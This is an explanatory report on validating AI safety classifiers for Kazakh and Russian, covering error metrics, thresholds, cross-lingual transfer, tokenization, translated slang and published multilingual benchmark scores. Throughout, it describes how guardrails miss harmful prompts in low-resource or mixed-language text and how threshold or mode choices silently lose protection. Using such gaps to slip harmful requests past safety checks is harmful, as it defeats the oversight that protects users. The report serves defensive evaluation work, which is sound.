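# Validating safety classifiers language by language: Kazakh, Russian and the limits of cross-lingual transfer

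## What is a safety classifier, and what does validating one establish?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that classifies text by whether it breaks a safety policy, the written rules that define which content counts as harmful. Companies run safety classifiers alongside chatbots to block, for example, a request for bomb-making instructions or an answer that supplies them. Developers usually measure a classifier's errors in English and a few other large languages, but people use it in many more. Kazakhstan is a useful place to check whether the measured error rates hold in other languages, because its residents switch daily between Kazakh and Russian, which share most of an alphabet but come from unrelated families.

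### Where the classifier sits

A safety classifier can check a user's prompt and block it before it reaches the chat model, or check the chat model's answer before the user sees it. An operator can use either check or both. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) traces the usual design to Llama Guard, a 2023 model. In this design, the developer lists hazards in the classifier's instructions, and the classifier returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names the hazards it found.

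Newer classifiers return more than that. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application's rules. The model also assigns a category, such as violence or self-harm. One variant checks each token (a word or part of one) as the chat model generates it, so an operator can stop a harmful answer before it is finished.

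When Qwen3Guard judges an answer, it adds a separate line that marks whether the answer is a refusal. Refusals come from the chat model, which has been trained to decline harmful requests. The classifier is a separate system that makes its own mistakes. Suppose someone asks in Kazakh how to poison a neighbour, the classifier passes the prompt, and the chat model declines to help. No harm results, but the classifier has still missed a harmful prompt, and the miss will matter if the operator switches to a less cautious chat model. Classifiers also make the opposite mistake, such as blocking a pharmacist's ordinary question that the chat model would have answered well.

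Some classifiers are designed to make these judgements separately. PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier, predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models. When a chatbot refuses a harmful prompt, a good classifier should label the prompt harmful and the response harmless. Tests of chat models, such as the Kazakh and Russian question set Qorǵau, therefore cannot replace tests of classifiers. The fact that a chatbot rarely gives harmful answers in Kazakh does not show how many harmful Kazakh prompts the classifier in front of it would catch.

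### Counting the errors

In an invented example, an operator collects 1,000 messages, human reviewers label 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless, and the operator runs a classifier on all of them.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision looks at the flagged messages only and gives the share that really are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

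F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

Papers on guard models often report F1 alone, usually multiplied by 100. This makes models easy to rank but hides which kind of error each one makes. A second classifier might catch 64 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flag 16 of the 900 harmless ones. Its precision is 80% and its recall 64%, the reverse of the first classifier's figures, so its F1 is also 0.71. It lets 36 harmful messages through where the first lets 20 through, and it wrongly blocks 16 harmless ones where the first blocks 45. The same classifier would probably not suit both a crisis line and a homework helper. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open multilingual classifier, treats this trade-off as the central problem of guard design. It notes that a model that relies too heavily on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also block harmless users.

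F1 also depends on the share of harmful messages in the test set, which matters when comparing languages. If the first classifier, with its 80% recall and 5% false positive rate, is run on 10,000 messages of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of them but now flags 495 harmless ones, so precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. If a Kazakh test set and a Russian one contain different shares of harmful text, their F1 scores will differ even where the classifier errs at identical rates in both. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on that share, so a comparison between languages needs both.

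Many classifiers give each text a score and label it harmful if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually also lowers recall. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in all its experiments, so a text that scored 0.6 would count as harmful in a prompt but harmless in a response. A threshold chosen on Russian text may be too high for Kazakh if the classifier tends to give Kazakh texts lower scores for the same content.

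### What a validation result covers

Validating a classifier means measuring its errors on labelled data that represent a stated use, under a stated policy and threshold. The result applies only to that population of texts, policy, threshold and version of the model. Changing any of these can change the measured error rates substantially, even if all the texts are still in English.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares classifiers on seven sets of English prompts. Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) has an F1 of 53.8 on the ToxicChat set and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests. Newer versions are not always better. Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) scores lower than Llama Guard 3 on all seven sets, averaging 75.9 against 79.4.

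Strictness matters just as much. Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The largest model's F1 on the Aegis test set is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 against 68.8. This is probably because the people who labelled the two sets applied different standards for what counts as unsafe; the Qwen Team also complains that safety datasets follow conflicting policies. The team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each set. An operator has to choose one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86 on the same sets, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

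Conflicting policies can make it impossible to compare classifiers. The *Distillation Recipe* did not score several well-known classifiers against its own because the lists of hazards were too different.

A new language can change both the population and the meaning of the policy, even if the policy's wording stays the same. People may raise different subjects in Kazakh than in Russian, and different people may be writing. Qwen3Guard's policy, for instance, covers insults and deliberate falsehoods about historical events and public figures. Deciding what is an insult in Kazakh, or which claim about Kazakh history is false, takes knowledge that an English-language reviewer is unlikely to have. Local law also adds categories. Article 23 of Kazakhstan's new constitution, in the English text of the Constitute Project's *Kazakhstan 2026* (2026), forbids propaganda of social, national, ethnic or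 religious "discord". Qwen3Guard's policy lists hate speech and extremism, which overlap with discord but don't match it exactly, so someone has to decide how to treat the differences before labelling any messages.

A developer's list of supported languages may include some in which the classifier has not been validated. A language is supported if the developer says the classifier works in it, as the Qwen Team say of 119 languages and dialects. It is tested if a score has been published for it, and validated only if that score meets a stated requirement for a stated use.

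### Kazakh beside Russian

Kazakh is a low-resource language, meaning that little text and labelled data is available for training and testing models. In *KazMMLU*, a test of school and university knowledge, Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found few models and benchmarks made for Kazakh. They also noted that most multilingual datasets that include Kazakh rely on translation from English.

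Kazakh belongs to the Turkic family and builds words by adding suffixes. *Үй* is "house", *үйлер* is "houses" and *үйлерімізде* is "in our houses", which takes three words in Russian, a Slavic language. Kazakhs in Kazakhstan write mainly in Cyrillic, using the 33 letters of the Russian alphabet and nine more for Kazakh sounds. The government plans to switch to Latin script but has postponed the change to 2031.

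Kazakh is the state language of Kazakhstan. Under Article 9 of the new constitution, state bodies officially use Russian "along with" Kazakh. The wording in the previous constitution was "equally", and the change drew a backlash in Russia, according to Meduza's *After deadly protests forced reforms in 2022* (2026).

Kazakhstan's most recent census, in 2021, counted 19.2 million people, of whom 70.4% were ethnic Kazakhs and 15.5% ethnic Russians, according to the Bureau of National Statistics' *Population of Kazakhstan 2009-2021*. By June 2026 the population had reached almost 20.6 million, according to bureau figures reported in Radio Azattyq's *Бюро нацстатистики* (2026). In the census, 80.1% of people aged five and over spoke Kazakh and 83.7% spoke Russian. Among people over five, 44.9% spoke two languages and another 28.6% spoke three, according to the news site El.kz. Many people still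 don't speak Kazakh, including 2.1 million ethnic Russians, according to Meduza.

These are self-reports, and the Eurasian Research Institute suspects that they overstate people's knowledge of both Kazakh and English. The language people speak at home may be a better guide. Central Asia Barometer's *What language do the Kazakhs speak at home* reports that 38% of respondents to a national survey spoke mostly Russian at home in the autumn of 2022, down from 52% when the survey began. Two-thirds of people under 30 spoke mostly Kazakh at home, while 54% of those over 60 spoke mostly Russian. Kazakh also dominated in the countryside and in the west and south, while Russian dominated in much of the north. A sample of Russian messages from Kazakhstan would therefore probably over-represent older people and northerners, and an operator who validated a classifier on it would have tested it on the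 wrong population for Kazakh.

In Astana, the capital, 64% of respondents spoke mostly Kazakh at home, yet about 58% of the city's school-leavers in 2023 chose to sit the national test in Russian, according to the Eurasian Research Institute. The two figures cover different people, but they suggest that many residents use one language with their families and another for study. Neither figure shows which language residents type into a chatbot, and they may often use both at once. Linguists call this code-switching, and it produces mixed text, which combines two languages, often within a sentence. Even teachers in Kazakh-language schools fall back on Russian and English to explain a lesson, according to research that Zharkynbekova, Ayupova and colleagues (2026) review in *Digital linguistic sovereignty and Kazakh language policy in the digital environment*.

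Chatbot use in Kazakh is growing quickly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) named Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese as the languages whose share of active users had risen most, in percentage terms, since July 2023. The comparison included only languages with at least a million active users, and OpenAI assigns each user to the language of most of their messages, so at least a million adults write to ChatGPT mainly in Kazakh, not counting those who write mostly in Russian and sometimes in Kazakh. Schools and universities will add more. *Kazakh, Azerbaijani Emerge as Fastest-Growing Languages on ChatGPT* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's education system is to receive some 165,000 free ChatGPT licences, most of them for teachers. The state also has its own assistant, eGov GPT. A missed prompt can also do more harm than before, because a harmful request may now set off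 actions in other software where it once produced only text, as *HaloGuard 1.0* points out.

### The bilingual transfer assumption

The bilingual transfer assumption is the untested belief that a result in one of a community's languages holds in its other language. An operator in Kazakhstan who has a good result in Russian and none in Kazakh will be tempted to reason that the classifier works in Russian, that most people who write Kazakh also know Russian, and that the classifier will therefore work for them. This reasoning fails because the users' knowledge of both languages has no bearing on how the classifier handles a Kazakh sentence.

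In the English-to-Kazakh form, the operator concludes that Kazakh is covered from an English score and a developer's statement that the model is multilingual. English has much less in common with Kazakh than Russian does. Russian and Kazakh share an alphabet, many borrowed words and the subjects that people in Kazakhstan discuss, while only 35.1% of people in the country reported in the census that they knew English.

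Either form could be true for a given classifier, but if one is false, the figures an operator already has will not show it. Suppose recall is 80% in Russian and 50% in Kazakh, and equal numbers of harmful messages arrive in each language. The service then catches 65% of harmful messages overall and misses half of those in Kazakh, while a test in Russian still shows 80%. Zharkynbekova and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that including a language in multilingual models does not provide comparable security unless developers also have specialised data from the region.

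## Why might a classifier carry over to another language, and what can go wrong?

A classifier can flag harmful messages in a language without being trained on labelled examples in that language. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and it works often enough to make the bilingual transfer assumption sensible. The assumption remains uncertain because transfer depends on several steps, any of which can fail in Kazakh.

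### How transfer works

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes a simple classifier built on XLM-R, a model that other researchers had pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages, including Kazakh. In pretraining, the model repeatedly fills in missing words and comes to represent each text as a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. Words for the same thing tend to appear in similar contexts in every language, and names, numbers and borrowed words recur across languages, so texts with similar meanings end up near each other. This happens without anyone specifying that the Russian word *яд* and the Kazakh word *у* both mean "poison".

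Bansal and Mishra then added a final layer that labels each vector safe or unsafe. They trained the whole model on some 30,000 labelled English examples and on machine translations of them into twelve other languages, including Russian. In effect, this training draws a boundary through the space. If **h** is the vector for a text, the final layer computes a score

s = **w** · **h** + b

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant b. The classifier then compares s with its threshold.

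When a Kazakh message arrives, the classifier computes its vector and applies the same weights and threshold. If the vector for a Kazakh question about poisoning a dog is close to the vector for its Russian equivalent, the classifier will flag both. Classifiers built on chat models, such as Qwen3Guard, generate a verdict as text instead of using a separate layer, but they also rely on different languages sharing one vector space. Transfer can work nearly as well as training on the target language. On machine-translated tests in Assamese, a classifier that Bansal and Mishra trained only on Hindi, a related language, scored within one F1 point of a classifier trained on Assamese.

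Chat models seem to carry a sense of harm across languages in much the same way. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, took three open chat models and ten well-resourced languages, including Russian. They averaged the models' internal vectors for harmful prompts (**μ**_H) and for harmless ones (**μ**_N). The difference between the two averages gives a direction running from harmless to harmful:

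**v** = (**μ**_H − **μ**_N) / ‖**μ**_H − **μ**_N‖

Projecting a new prompt's vector onto this direction gives it a harmfulness score, s = **h** · **v**. The researchers scored prompts in six low-resource languages, including Swahili and Burmese, that were not used to calculate the direction. Harmful prompts still tended to score well above harmless ones, but the models refused only 43.9% of them, against 87.9% in the ten well-resourced languages. The harmfulness signal therefore carried over much better than refusal did. The study did not include Kazakh and tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

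### Too little Kazakh text

The shared space depends on pretraining text, and Kazakh has little of it. Tukenov (2026), in *SozKZ*, gathered 28.4 million documents from 18 sources and kept 13.7 million after cleaning, or about 9 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, nearly all the good Kazakh text Tukenov could find was too little for a model of 587 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Koto, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*, had 19.45 billion Kazakh tokens for their chat model, but part of that was machine-translated or synthetic.

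Cleaning also tends to remove the kind of text that a safety classifier will have to classify. Tukenov discarded texts of under 50 characters and any that a language identifier did not recognise as Kazakh. Koto and colleagues required at least 20% of a text to consist of letters that only Kazakh uses. Such filters would probably reject a short message that is half Russian, or one whose writer typed *к* for *қ* because the Russian keyboard is quicker. These rules are sensible for building a clean corpus, but they mean that a model may have been trained on a good deal of Kazakh news and very little Kazakh chat.

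Two classifiers with the same fine-tuning can therefore differ greatly in a weak language. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models", which choose between options and attach a probability to each, on tasks that included safety judgements. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil compared with English, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had a model in each group; the one built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points and the other lost 3.0. The groups were nearly level in German and Spanish, so those scores could not have predicted the Tamil result. Fine-tuning may reduce the weakness, since an untuned Qwen3.5 model had it in Tamil and the two published models built on that model did not. The study did not test Kazakh, but two classifiers with equal Russian scores could differ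 there in the same way.

### Words in pieces

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pairs in a large corpus. A common English word becomes one token, but a Kazakh word is split into several because it is rare in the corpus and has many suffixes.

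The Kazakh word *жүгіруіңнен* ("from your running") consists of *жүгір* (run), *-у* (which turns the verb into a noun), *-ің* (your) and *-нен* (from), so a tokenizer that followed the grammar would need four tokens. *KazByte* (Akylzhanov, 2026) reports that the Qwen tokenizer needs 10 to 12 for a verb form with this meaning. The word has eleven letters, so the model gets roughly one token per letter and has to infer from the sequence that the word refers to running.

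Koto and colleagues expanded the Llama 3.1 tokenizer's vocabulary by 25% with Kazakh, Russian and Turkish entries, and measured the average number of tokens per word before and after.

| Language | Llama 3.1 tokenizer | Extended tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 4.73 | 2.04 |
| Russian | 2.56 | 2.21 |
| Turkish | 2.23 | 1.82 |

Some of the gap between Kazakh and Russian arises because Kazakh words carry more information, so tokens per word makes Kazakh look worse than tokens per sentence would. But Turkish builds words the same way, and the original tokenizer needed fewer than half as many tokens for it. Most of the Kazakh figure must therefore reflect how little Kazakh text the tokenizer was trained on. *Til-Tokenizer-128k*, which was designed primarily for Kazakh, also needs only about 2.3 tokens per word.

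It is less certain how much this fragmentation harms a classifier. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports that the tokenizers of two older models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, use 7.80 tokens per word in Bashkir, a close relative of Kazakh, against 3.58 in Turkish. Tokens per word tracked the quality of the results in that study, but it compared only three models. *TabiBERT* (2025), a report on a Turkish model, repeats an earlier study's warning that the measure does not always predict performance. Tukenov credits a purpose-built Kazakh tokenizer with the SozKZ models' good results in sorting texts by topic. That evidence is weak, because all four models, from 50 million to 587 million parameters, scored exactly 25.5%, and they may have been assigning the same topic to every text.

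Still, Kazakh may pose a particular problem for safety classifiers because it puts negation inside the verb. *Өлтіремін* means "I will kill" and *өлтірмеймін* means "I will not kill", while Russian would add the separate and very common word *не*. If the tokenizer breaks both verbs into small pieces, the classifier may detect the reference to killing but miss the suffix that reverses the meaning.

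### Slang, euphemism and local harms

Labelled safety data in Kazakh is often translated from English. For the Sherkala chat model's safety training, Koto and colleagues machine-translated 100,000 English prompts and answers, and also had annotators write prompts about Kazakhstan. Translation handles formal requests reasonably well but slang badly. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts. They found that "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in one case, and "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink". A classifier trained on such examples learns to flag questions about warming up a car instead of questions about stealing one.

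Euphemisms are harder still because the words also have harmless meanings. Russian-speaking drug buyers call a hidden package a *закладка*, which otherwise means "bookmark". If a translator creating training examples used *бетбелгі*, the ordinary Kazakh word for bookmark, the result would be a sentence that buyers are unlikely to write. A Kazakh speaker would more probably keep the Russian word and add a Kazakh ending, as in *закладканы*. A classifier trained on Russian might catch that if its training data included the slang.

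Some harms have no good equivalent in the training data. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 prompts that had perfect translations but were unusually hard for chat models to handle safely in the other language. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as references to the FBI or to American racial slurs. The sample is small, and the researchers call the explanation plausible rather than confirmed. Kazakh messages also contain ideas that an English dataset lacks. *Алып қашу*, literally "taking and running away", can mean bride kidnapping or an elopement that the couple have agreed on. A policy that bans help with kidnapping covers the first in principle. But a young man asking his friends when to "take" a girl from her hostel does not sound much like the kidnappings in an English training set, and whoever wrote the policy may never have considered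 how to tell it from an elopement.

### What Kazakh gains from Russian

Russian training data should help in some ways, because Kazakh and Russian spell some borrowed words alike. Some of these words, such as *бомба* (bomb) and *наркотик* (narcotic), matter a great deal to a safety classifier. A Kazakh message about making a bomb contains a string that also appears in the classifier's Russian training examples of the same offence.

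Sharing an alphabet with Russian gives Kazakh only limited help. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer splits Kazakh into almost twice as many tokens per word as Russian. It has single tokens for frequent Russian letter sequences, but most Kazakh suffixes don't match them, and letters absent from Russian, such as *ң* and *ғ*, interrupt sequences that otherwise would. Even an exact match can mislead a model, because the Kazakh word for poison, *у*, is spelled the same as one of the most common Russian prepositions, meaning "at" or "by". A model trained on plenty of Kazakh text can tell the two apart from context, but one trained on very little may favour the Russian meaning.

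Borrowed words are also spread unevenly across types of harm. Threats, insults and family violence draw largely on native vocabulary, such as *өлтіру*, "to kill", which looks nothing like Russian *убить*. A test made up mostly of questions about bombs and drugs, where borrowed words are more common, could therefore overstate how well a Russian-trained classifier handles Kazakh. Turkish has related roots and suffixes (its word for "to kill" is *öldürmek*), but it uses Latin letters, while Kazakh and Russian use Cyrillic. Kazakhstan's planned move to Latin script would make written Kazakh less similar to Russian and might make it more similar to Turkish.

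Sharing a script does not guarantee good transfer in other languages either. Bansal and Mishra tested their larger classifier on eleven low-resource languages. Icelandic did worst even though it uses the Latin alphabet, and Georgian, which has its own alphabet, did better than Afrikaans. They attribute the Icelandic result to complex word forms that the tokenizer breaks up. Kazakh also has complex word forms, so it may have the same problem.

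### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

Even if none of these problems is severe, and the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages exactly as well in Kazakh as in Russian, it can still fail. In an invented example, harmful Russian messages score 2 on average and harmless ones 0. Every Kazakh score is one point lower, so the averages are 1 and −1. Scores in each of the four groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The operator uses a threshold of 1, midway between the Russian averages, for both languages.

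| | Russian | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful messages | 2 | 1 |
| Average score, harmless messages | 0 | −1 |
| Recall at threshold 1 | 84% | 50% |
| False positive rate at threshold 1 | 16% | 2% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The threshold is one standard deviation below the average score for harmful Russian messages, so the classifier catches 84% of them, assuming the scores are normally distributed. In Kazakh, the threshold equals the average score for harmful messages, so the classifier misses half of them.

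The last row of the table describes the classifier without reference to any one threshold. To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, start with a threshold so high that the classifier flags nothing, then lower it gradually and plot recall against the false positive rate at each step. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In this example the difference between the two scores has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the area is

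Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Taking one point off every Kazakh score leaves the differences between them unchanged. The two languages therefore share the same curve, but a threshold of 1 picks out a different point on it in each. If the operator lowered the Kazakh threshold to 0, recall would return to 84% and the false positive rate to 16%.

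An operator might not notice that the classifier misses half of the harmful Kazakh messages. If 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages arrive in each language, it wrongly blocks about 143 Russian messages and only about 20 Kazakh ones, so Kazakh users have less to complain about. F1 is also misleading, because it is higher in Kazakh (0.59) than in Russian (0.51).

Choosing one threshold for both languages does not solve the problem. At 0.5, halfway between the two best settings, recall would be 93% in Russian and 69% in Kazakh, and the classifier would wrongly flag 31% of harmless Russian messages. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends calibrating for each language separately and never on pooled data. However, the system must then identify the language first, which is harder in low-resource languages, and text that mixes the two languages fits neither group.

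Real classifiers are messier than this, but a similar shift does occur. In the three chat models that Aziz and colleagues examined, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages, though the scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers restored many of the missing refusals by pushing the models' internal vectors along the harmfulness direction, and low-resource languages needed a bigger push.

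Ranking can also get worse. Du and colleagues chose, for each of their models, the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were correct. At the same threshold, 93.4% of accepted answers were correct in Russian and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled between English and Tamil. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. The area under the curve fell from 0.895 to 0.853, a loss that changing the threshold cannot recover. To get back to 95% in Tamil, the models could accept only 60% of their answers, compared with 85% in English.

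A shift between languages does not always make the weaker language less safe. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of commercial chat models in ten languages and found 22 that gave unsafe answers most often in English. An operator who lowered the Kazakh threshold without testing it first could block harmless messages for no benefit.

### Failing to understand and failing to apply the policy

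When a classifier lets a harmful Kazakh message through, it may have failed to extract the meaning, or it may have represented the meaning well enough but still not labelled the message harmful, as happens when the threshold is wrong. The output is the same in both cases, but the first problem calls for more Kazakh pretraining text, a better tokenizer or another base model, while the second may need only a new threshold or some labelled Kazakh examples.

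Earlier researchers mostly blamed poor comprehension, arguing that models struggle to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in languages they understand poorly. Aziz and colleagues argue that this cannot explain many of the failures they saw, because the harmfulness score still separated the prompts that the models answered. Du and colleagues offer indirect support. Their models identified the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English, but their accuracy in judging toxicity fell by 20 points in Thai and 37 in Swahili on human-translated texts. However, identifying a topic requires little understanding, since a model can recognise that a message is about medicine without grasping that the writer wants to know a fatal dose.

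The pattern of errors across messages gives another clue. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners use it to find questions that are unfair to one group of pupils. It estimates the probability that chat model j responds safely to prompt i in language L:

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here σ converts the result into a probability, and α_i measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. The model's general safety is θ_j, δ_jL adjusts it for the language, and β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English. The last two terms matter most here. γ_L is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ_iL is the remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. A large γ for Kazakh would point to a general problem, such as a shifted threshold or poor comprehension throughout. Large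 values of τ on a few prompts would be a reason to check those prompts for mistranslations, slang or unfamiliar customs. In the study, prompts about theft and weapons tended to have larger τ than prompts about discrimination.

To separate the two kinds of failure directly, an evaluator could take a set of harmful Kazakh messages and run two further tests on each. The first checks whether the underlying model can answer plain questions about the message, such as what the writer wants to do and to whom. The second checks whether the classifier flags a careful human translation of the message into Russian. For messages the classifier missed in Kazakh, the results would suggest the following causes.

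| Questions about the Kazakh text | Russian translation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Flagged | The model did not understand the Kazakh |
| Right answers | Flagged | It understood but did not apply the policy in Kazakh |
| Right answers | Missed | The policy or the training data does not cover this harm |

In the second case, the evaluator should first look at the scores. If the missed messages score just below the threshold but still above harmless ones, the threshold is probably the problem. This check is harder when the classifier returns only a label, and the method Aziz and colleagues used requires access to the model's internal vectors.

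Harmless messages need the same treatment, because a classifier that flags any text it cannot process will have high recall but many false positives. Sentence pairs such as "I will kill him" and "I will not kill him", which differ by one suffix in Kazakh, can test whether the classifier detects negation. If it scores the two differently in Russian but the same in Kazakh, it has probably missed the Kazakh negation. If it scores them the same in both languages, it is responding only to the verb, and the problem has little to do with Kazakh.

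## How large are the measured differences between languages?

A classifier may score equally well in two languages, or its F1 score may be more than 75 points lower in one than in the other. The gap depends on how its developers trained it, what kind of harm the test covers and which errors the score counts. The main comparisons report scores for Russian and other major languages but not for Kazakh, so an operator in Kazakhstan has to judge which of those results would apply to Kazakh.

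### Toxic prompts in 40 languages

RTP-LX is a collection of toxic prompts, such as insults and hate speech, in many languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses it to compare Qwen's classifiers with seven others, and gives F1 scores for ten languages and an average for 30 more.

| Classifier | English | Russian | Arabic | Average of 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard (8B) | 95.4 | 64.0 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
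| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 63.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 76.1 | 74.1 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 91.2 | 91.3 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 92.1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 74.8 | 68.0 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

An operator who chose by English score would pick NemoGuard, which has the lowest average across the 30 other languages. WildGuard does even worse in Arabic, where it misses nearly everything. If P is precision and R is recall, then

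R = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

With an F1 of 0.173, recall comes to about 10% for any precision between 50% and 100%.

PolyGuard is a useful comparison for WildGuard because its training data includes translations of WildGuard's English examples, as Bansal and Mishra explain, along with real conversations in several languages. The data covers 17 languages, including Russian and Arabic, and PolyGuard scores no lower in Russian than in English. It averages 78.6 across the 30 other languages, at most eight of which are among those 17, so it had no labelled safety data for most of them. That is good evidence for transfer, although the average is about 13 points below the English score. The two classifiers also have different base models, so the translations may not fully explain the difference in their results.

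Llama Guard 3 scores 50.0 in English and only four points lower across the 30 other languages, but a small gap is no use if the classifier does badly in every language.

The Russian column matters most for the bilingual transfer assumption. Every classifier in the table scores higher in Russian than on average in the 30 other languages, by between 3 and 28 points. An operator who used a Russian score to predict the result in a less common language would usually have overestimated it. The average may also overstate performance in the weakest languages, since an average of 78.6 could include one language at 90 and another at 50. For this reason, *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* recommends reporting results for each language separately.

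Small differences between papers mean little, because two teams can get results about seven points apart from the same classifier on the same test. *YuFeng-XGuard*, from another team at Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, repeats much of the Qwen Team's comparison. On RTP-LX, it reports an average of 79.5 for PolyGuard, close to the Qwen Team's 80.9, but 50.8 for WildGuard, compared with the Qwen Team's 43.9. The teams may have worded the instructions differently.

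Most classifiers' scores drop less outside English when they judge chatbots' answers than when they judge prompts. On PolyGuard-Response, a test in 17 languages, WildGuard scores 74.5 in English, 71.5 in Russian and 44.4 in Arabic, while the scores the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists for its own 8B model all lie between 76.6 and 78.9. This test uses different material and covers mostly widely spoken languages, so the smaller gaps don't prove that answers are easier to judge than prompts in a language like Kazakh.

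### Strict and loose modes

In loose mode, Qwen3Guard does not count controversial content as unsafe. On RTP-LX, switching the 8B model from strict to loose mode lowers its score by 17 points in English, 24 in Russian, 45 in Arabic and an average of 40 in the 30 other languages. The model evidently labels many toxic prompts "unsafe" in English but only "controversial" elsewhere. Strict mode largely hides this difference because it counts both labels as unsafe. An operator who validated the classifier in strict mode and later switched to loose mode to reduce complaints could therefore lose most of the protection in another language while losing only a little in English.

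The amount of safety training data does not explain the pattern. Spanish makes up 2.7% of Qwen3Guard's training examples and loses 12 points in the switch, while Arabic makes up 4.7% and loses 45.

The kind of harm matters more. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, the same switch lowers the score by 36 points on RTP-LX but by only four on PolyGuard's multilingual prompts, where F1 falls from 86.6 to 82.6. PolyGuard's prompts are largely requests for a chatbot's help, and Qwen3Guard seems to label harmful requests "unsafe" more consistently across languages than it does insults.

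One published table, in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), contradicts these results. It lists Qwen3Guard alongside the paper's own classifier and shows almost the same scores for Qwen3Guard's two modes.

| F1 for Qwen3Guard (8B), average over RTP-LX | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 85.0 | 48.8 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | 84.8 | 48.9 |
| Wang and Li | 84.8 | 84.9 |

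The Qwen Team does not report the 48.8 directly, but it can be calculated from the figures for the ten languages and the average for the other 30. It agrees almost exactly with the figure in *YuFeng-XGuard*. Wang and Li's table also shows signs of a copying error. Its row for the 4B model in strict mode matches the Qwen Team's row for the 8B model except for one digit, and two rows with different numbers have the same label. The 40-point loss is therefore the more credible figure. Wang and Li also report that their own classifier scores 98.6 on the 30 other languages and 90.5 in English. Someone else needs to check this result before an operator relies on it.

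### The best case for transfer

The strongest evidence that transfer can work comes from CREST, a classifier that Bansal and Mishra trained in 13 languages. They tested it on six sets of prompts in 11 low-resource languages that it had not seen in safety training. The larger version averages 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in the low-resource languages. The smaller version varies more, averaging 83.7 in English and between 77.7 (Thai) and 85.7 (Javanese) in the low-resource languages.

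A classifier trained on Hindi nearly matched one trained directly on Assamese when tested in Assamese (83.9 against 84.7), and slightly beat one trained directly on Sindhi when tested in Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6). Across 15 languages of India and its neighbours, the Hindi-trained classifier averaged 85.6 and the Sindhi-trained one 78.0. Labelled data in a large related language can therefore be more useful than the same data in a small one, probably because the base model handles the large language better.

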